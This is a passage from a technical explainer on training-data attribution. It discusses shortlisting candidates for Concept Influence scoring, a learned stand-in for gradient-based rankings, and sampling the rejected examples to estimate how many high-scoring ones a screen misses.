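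Taking the top 5% of each topic or data source, instead of the top 5% overall, would recover some of these examples. A correct hair-clip answer projects to 1, so the wrong answer ranks first among hair-clip problems. The investigator could also train the first step to reproduce gradient-based rankings. *Influcoder* (2026) trains a small text model to do this and reports that the model processes examples 18 times faster than the quickest comparable substitute. The model still needs gradients for training, and it would need retraining for a concept because its targets are particular outputs.

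An investigator can also estimate how many high-scoring examples the screen rejects by computing Concept Influence for a random sample of the rejects. Scoring 5,000 of them takes 1.6 hours. Suppose 1,000 shortlisted examples score above some threshold, and so do 10 of the 5,000 sampled rejects. At that rate, about 1,900 of all 950,000 rejects would score above the threshold, so the screen has rejected roughly two thirds of the high-scoring examples. The investigator should then enlarge the shortlist or use a different first step. But a sample of this size can't rule out rare causes. If the screen had rejected 100 harmful examples, the sample would have only about a 40% chance of including any of them.
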